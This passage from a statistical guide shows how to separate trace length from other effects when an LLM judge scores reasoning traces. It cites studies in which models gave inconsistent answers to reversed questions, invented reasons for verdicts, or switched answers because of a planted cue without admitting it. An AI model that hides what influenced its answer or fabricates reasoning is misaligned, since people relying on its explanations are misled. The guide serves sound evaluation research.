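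The split of the 32 points depends on three assumptions. One is that the effects add up, so that a broken ending lowers the yes rate by as many points in a text that has lost most of its content as in one that has lost little. This often fails when yes rates are close to 0% or 100%, where they have little room to move, but here they are in the middle of the range. Converting them with the z function used for d' gives a total fall of 0.83 standard deviations, of which 0.39 is the cut-off penalty, 0.11 length and 0.33 lost content. These proportions are almost the same as those in the split by points.

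The split also assumes that the penalty is equal in both sets. A judge might penalize A's traces more heavily because they stop a third of the way through, while B's stop near the end. If the penalty in A were 20 points, lost content would account for only 8.

Even for B, 15 points is an upper bound on the penalty, because the cut also removes a fifth of the content, possibly including the conclusion. The bound fails if the missing part would have made the judge less likely to accept the answer. If the break alone caused a 9-point drop, lost content would account for 19 of A's 32 points. Adding an unfinished sentence to complete traces, as described earlier, would measure the penalty more directly.

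The third assumption is that the rewrites are faithful. Length looks more important than it is if a rewrite drops a useful step, and less important if the rewrite tidies up a confused argument. The team can check for tidying by having the same model rewrite A's traces at their original length. If those rewrites scored 72%, the effect of length would be the 6-point difference between 72% and 66%.

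The matched comparison may also rest on very few texts. If A's shortest traces and B's longest yielded only 80 pairs, the 95% interval around the 17-point gap would run from about 2 to 32 points. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) split 50 mathematics questions into three groups of 16 or 17 by the length of the model's written reasoning. The paper's measure of hidden reasoning was positive in every group for both models, but one result could easily have been chance (p = 0.23), and groups of that size are too small to distinguish a weak effect from no effect.

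### Is a 3-point change real?

The same 400 questions appear in both versions of set B, so the team can compare the verdicts question by question:

| | Long version: yes | Long version: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Default version: yes** | 142 | 58 |
| **Default version: no** | 70 | 130 |

McNemar's test uses only the 128 questions on which the verdict changed. If length made no difference, about as many verdicts should turn to yes as to no. The test statistic is

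χ² = (70 − 58)² / (70 + 58) = 1.125

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so a split this uneven could easily occur by chance (p = 0.29).

The yes rate rose by 12 in 400, or 3 points. The standard error of a paired difference is

SE = √(70 + 58 − 12²/400) / 400 = 0.028

which gives a 95% interval of about −2.5 to 8.5 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated samples would widen the margin from 5.5 points to 6.9. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors whenever models answer the same questions.

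The result is not significant, but the experiment is too small to rule out an effect of length. The interval includes zero, the 4 points estimated from the rewrites, and 8 points, which would be two fifths of the gap between A and B.

To show that an effect is negligible, the team has to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, which is called the equivalence margin. Suppose the team chooses 5 points, a quarter of the gap. It can then call the two versions equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The interval here runs from −1.6 to 7.6, so the result is inconclusive, with no good evidence either that there is an effect or that any effect is small.

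The same data would pass the equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, so a team that chose its margin after seeing the results could get the conclusion it wanted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests from a method that fixes the bounds in advance. In the invented example, if length had no effect and verdicts changed as often as they did here, the team would need about 1,100 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

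The same paper includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The team could have B's model write a second set of traces at its default length and count how many verdicts change. If about 120 did, nearly all of the 128 changes above would be ordinary variation between attempts. As a positive control, the team could also plant obvious errors in the traces. If the yes rate doesn't fall, the judge is too insensitive for its other results to mean much.

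The calculations so far assume that the 400 items are independent. They would not be if B's model had written four traces for each of 100 questions, because a question on which longer reasoning helps once will probably be one on which it helps again. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) writes out Miller's correction, which for paired verdicts becomes

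SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

Here dᵢ is +1 if verdict i changed to yes, −1 if it changed to no and 0 if it stayed the same, and d̄ is their average. The sum covers every ordered pair of different items from the same question. If changes on the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would grow from 2.8 to 3.9 points and the interval would widen to between −4.6 and 10.6.

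McNemar's test has the same problem, and clustering can make an effect look significant when it isn't. A bootstrap avoids this if it resamples whole questions with all their traces, as the library *evalci* (2026) does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

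Running several checks also raises the chance of a false positive. With five independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 23% even if length has no effect. *evalci* can correct for this across all the comparisons made, including any the researcher might have preferred to leave out.

### Asking the question in reverse

Reversed questions like those of Dong and colleagues can show whether a change in the yes rate is only a change in preference for the word "yes". In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked 15 production models and one pretrained model 4,834 pairs of comparison questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. They filtered out pairs where the same answer to both questions could make sense, so a consistent model should say yes to one question in each pair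 and no to the other.

When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 198 times out of 200, which is correct. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no 126 times out of 200, which is wrong. It compared latitudes for the first question, but in many responses to the second, it reasoned that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

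Together, the two questions give a hit rate of 37% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so d' is about 2.0 and c about 1.3. Gemini's answers distinguished the two questions well but were strongly biased towards no, which is why the first question alone would suggest a nearly perfect model. Gemini was right 68% of the time, and with the same d' and no bias it would have been right about 84% of the time. These figures describe only one pair of questions, however many times the researchers sampled it.

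In the invented example, the reversed question would be whether the reasoning fails to support the answer. Call the change in the yes rate to the original question Δ₁ and the change for the reversed question Δ₂. If a preference for the word adds the same amount to both, then:

change in judgement = (Δ₁ − Δ₂) / 2

change in preference for "yes" = (Δ₁ + Δ₂) / 2

Longer traces raised the yes rate for B by 3 points. If the yes rate for the reversed question fell by 3 points, the whole change would come from the judgement. If it rose by 1 point instead, the judgement would have changed by 1 point and the preference for "yes" by 2. The two questions must be exact opposites. "Is the reasoning sound?" and "Is the reasoning misleading?" are not, since a judge could reasonably say no to both.

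Reversing a question can also change the facts a model recalls. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave one novel's length as more than 800 pages in most answers to one version of a question and as about 600 in all its answers to the other. This should matter less for a judge that reads a trace, because its input includes the relevant text, although it may still handle the negative wording badly.

Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions if the model was much more accurate on one version than the other and the difference matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. Between 0.04% and 13.5% of pairs met these criteria, depending on the model. The correlation between trace length and this inconsistency was only 0.009 across all models.

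But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more flagged pairs with a larger reasoning budget: about 12 with 64,000 tokens, compared with 2 with 1,024. With the smaller budget, at least one of ten responses lacked a clear verdict on 27.1% of questions, compared with 6.5% with the larger one. On some questions, the model declined to answer with the smaller budget but invented reasons for a yes or no with the larger one. This is another reason to count responses without a verdict separately.

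### Whether a trace admits the influence of a cue

The same checks could be applied to an existing yes/no measure. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the suggested option, as in the earlier experiment that trained Qwen3-4B with a length penalty. GPT-4o then judged whether the trace said that the cue had influenced the answer.

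On a question about temple-mound builders, the cue led a model to switch from the correct answer, the Mississippian culture, to the Hohokam culture. In one trace, the model noted that Mississippian seemed the best fit but decided to respect the professor's choice, which counts as an admission. In another, it only asserted that the Hohokam had built the mounds, which does not count as one.

Reasoning models admitted the influence far more often than comparable models without reasoning training, but their traces were also often two to five times as long. A longer trace has more room for an admission. If every stretch of text had the same chance of containing one, and a model admitted the influence at rate p, a trace r times as long would contain an admission with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. Applying this to the professor cue gives:

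| Model family | Median characters, non-reasoning → reasoning | Admissions, non-reasoning | Predicted at the longer length | Admissions, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1,619 → 3,394 | 6.5% | 13% | 59.4% |
| Qwen | 1,748 → 4,689 | 5.3% | 14% | 46.9% |
| Gemini | 1,746 → 7,577 | 13.0% | 45% | 68.2% |

The extra length explains little of the difference for DeepSeek and Qwen, but it could explain most of it for Gemini. This is particularly so because Gemini's 13.0% has a margin of 6.2 points, and using the upper end would raise the prediction to about 60%. The calculation is crude because admissions aren't spread evenly through a trace and each model switched its answer on a different set of questions.

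Chua and Evans report these lengths and discuss the objection that long traces may mention the cue only because they mention everything. They told the judge not to count merely repeating the cue as an admission. They also measured precision, the share of admissions in which the cue really had changed the answer, and combined it with the admission rate in an F1 score. On most cues, the reasoning models scored well above what random admissions would produce.

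Their figures for the professor cue also give a false-alarm rate, how often the judge reported an admission when the cue had not changed the answer. It was about 6% for DeepSeek-R1, 3% for the Qwen model and 14% for Gemini. All three are far below the admission rates in the table, so the judge was not labelling long traces yes indiscriminately. Gemini had the longest traces and the highest admission and false-alarm rates, which is consistent with length making a yes more likely. But Qwen had longer traces than DeepSeek and lower rates of both.

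Precision and F1 don't show what the admission rates would be at equal length, because a genuine admission may still be more likely in a longer trace. Chua and Evans did not match traces for length or truncate them, but they did compare pairs of responses in which the same model gave the same answer to the same question and only one response contained an admission. The response without the admission was shorter in 69% of pairs for Gemini, 82% for Qwen and 73% for DeepSeek.

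They concluded that penalising length in training may discourage admissions. That doesn't necessarily follow, since a trace may be longer simply because an admission takes up space. In the length-penalty experiment, the share of traces that a judge called faithful went up.

One result may be only weak evidence that length alone is not enough to produce an admission of influence. When the researchers inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, Gemini's traces had a median length of 8,184 characters, the longest in the study, and none admitted the influence. But this cue changed only 2.2% of Gemini's answers, compared with 1.4% when a neutral phrase was added to the prompt, so many of these traces may have had no influence to admit.

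Padding traces would be a better test of the judge. Researchers could take traces from DeepSeek's non-reasoning model that contain no admission and extend them to 3,400 characters by adding more discussion of the question. Every yes would then be a false alarm, and any increase could only come from the judge. They could also shorten DeepSeek-R1's traces while keeping each admission word for word. If the yes rate then fell, the judge would be responding to length or to the lost context.

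Truncation is a poor check here because a model often mentions the cue just before it settles on an answer, so cutting the trace would remove many admissions. But GPT-4o had to quote up to ten passages as evidence, so researchers could use the quotations to find where each admission begins. They could then count how many of DeepSeek-R1's traces contain an admission in the first 1,619 characters, which would compare the two models over the same amount of text without cutting off any trace. The count would be unfair to DeepSeek-R1 if it reaches its decision later than the other model.

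To find out whether longer traces lead to more admissions that the cue influenced the answer, researchers would have to prompt the non-reasoning model for longer traces and check that it produced them. Chua and Evans tried a related prompt, telling non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning. They found no significant increase in admissions, but they don't report whether the traces became longer. For the reversed question, researchers would ask the judge whether the trace fails to say that the cue influenced the answer.

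### Patterns of results

The table assumes that each change is larger than chance would produce, except in the last two rows.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The gap disappears in matched pairs, complete short rewrites lose about as much as the gap, and padding the short texts closes it | Length explains the gap |
| The gap remains in matched pairs, and rewriting or padding changes little | Something other than length explains the gap |
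| The gap disappears in matched pairs, but rewriting and padding change little | Content or difficulty that varies with length explains the gap |
| Truncation lowers the yes rate sharply, but complete short rewrites do not | The fall comes from the broken ending or lost content, not length |
| An unfinished sentence added to complete texts lowers the yes rate about as much as truncation | The cut-off penalty explains most of the fall |
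| Prompting for longer texts raises the yes rate, but padding the originals to the same length does not | The additional content matters, not the number of words |
| The yes rate rises with length by a similar amount, in z units, for items that deserve yes and items that deserve no | The criterion has shifted, or length adds the same apparent evidence to both |
| The yes rate rises with length for both the question and its exact opposite | Length has increased the preference for the word "yes" |
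| The difference is not significant, and its 90% interval extends beyond the equivalence margin | The experiment is inconclusive |
| The whole 90% interval lies within an equivalence margin fixed in advance | Any effect of the change in length is too small to matter |
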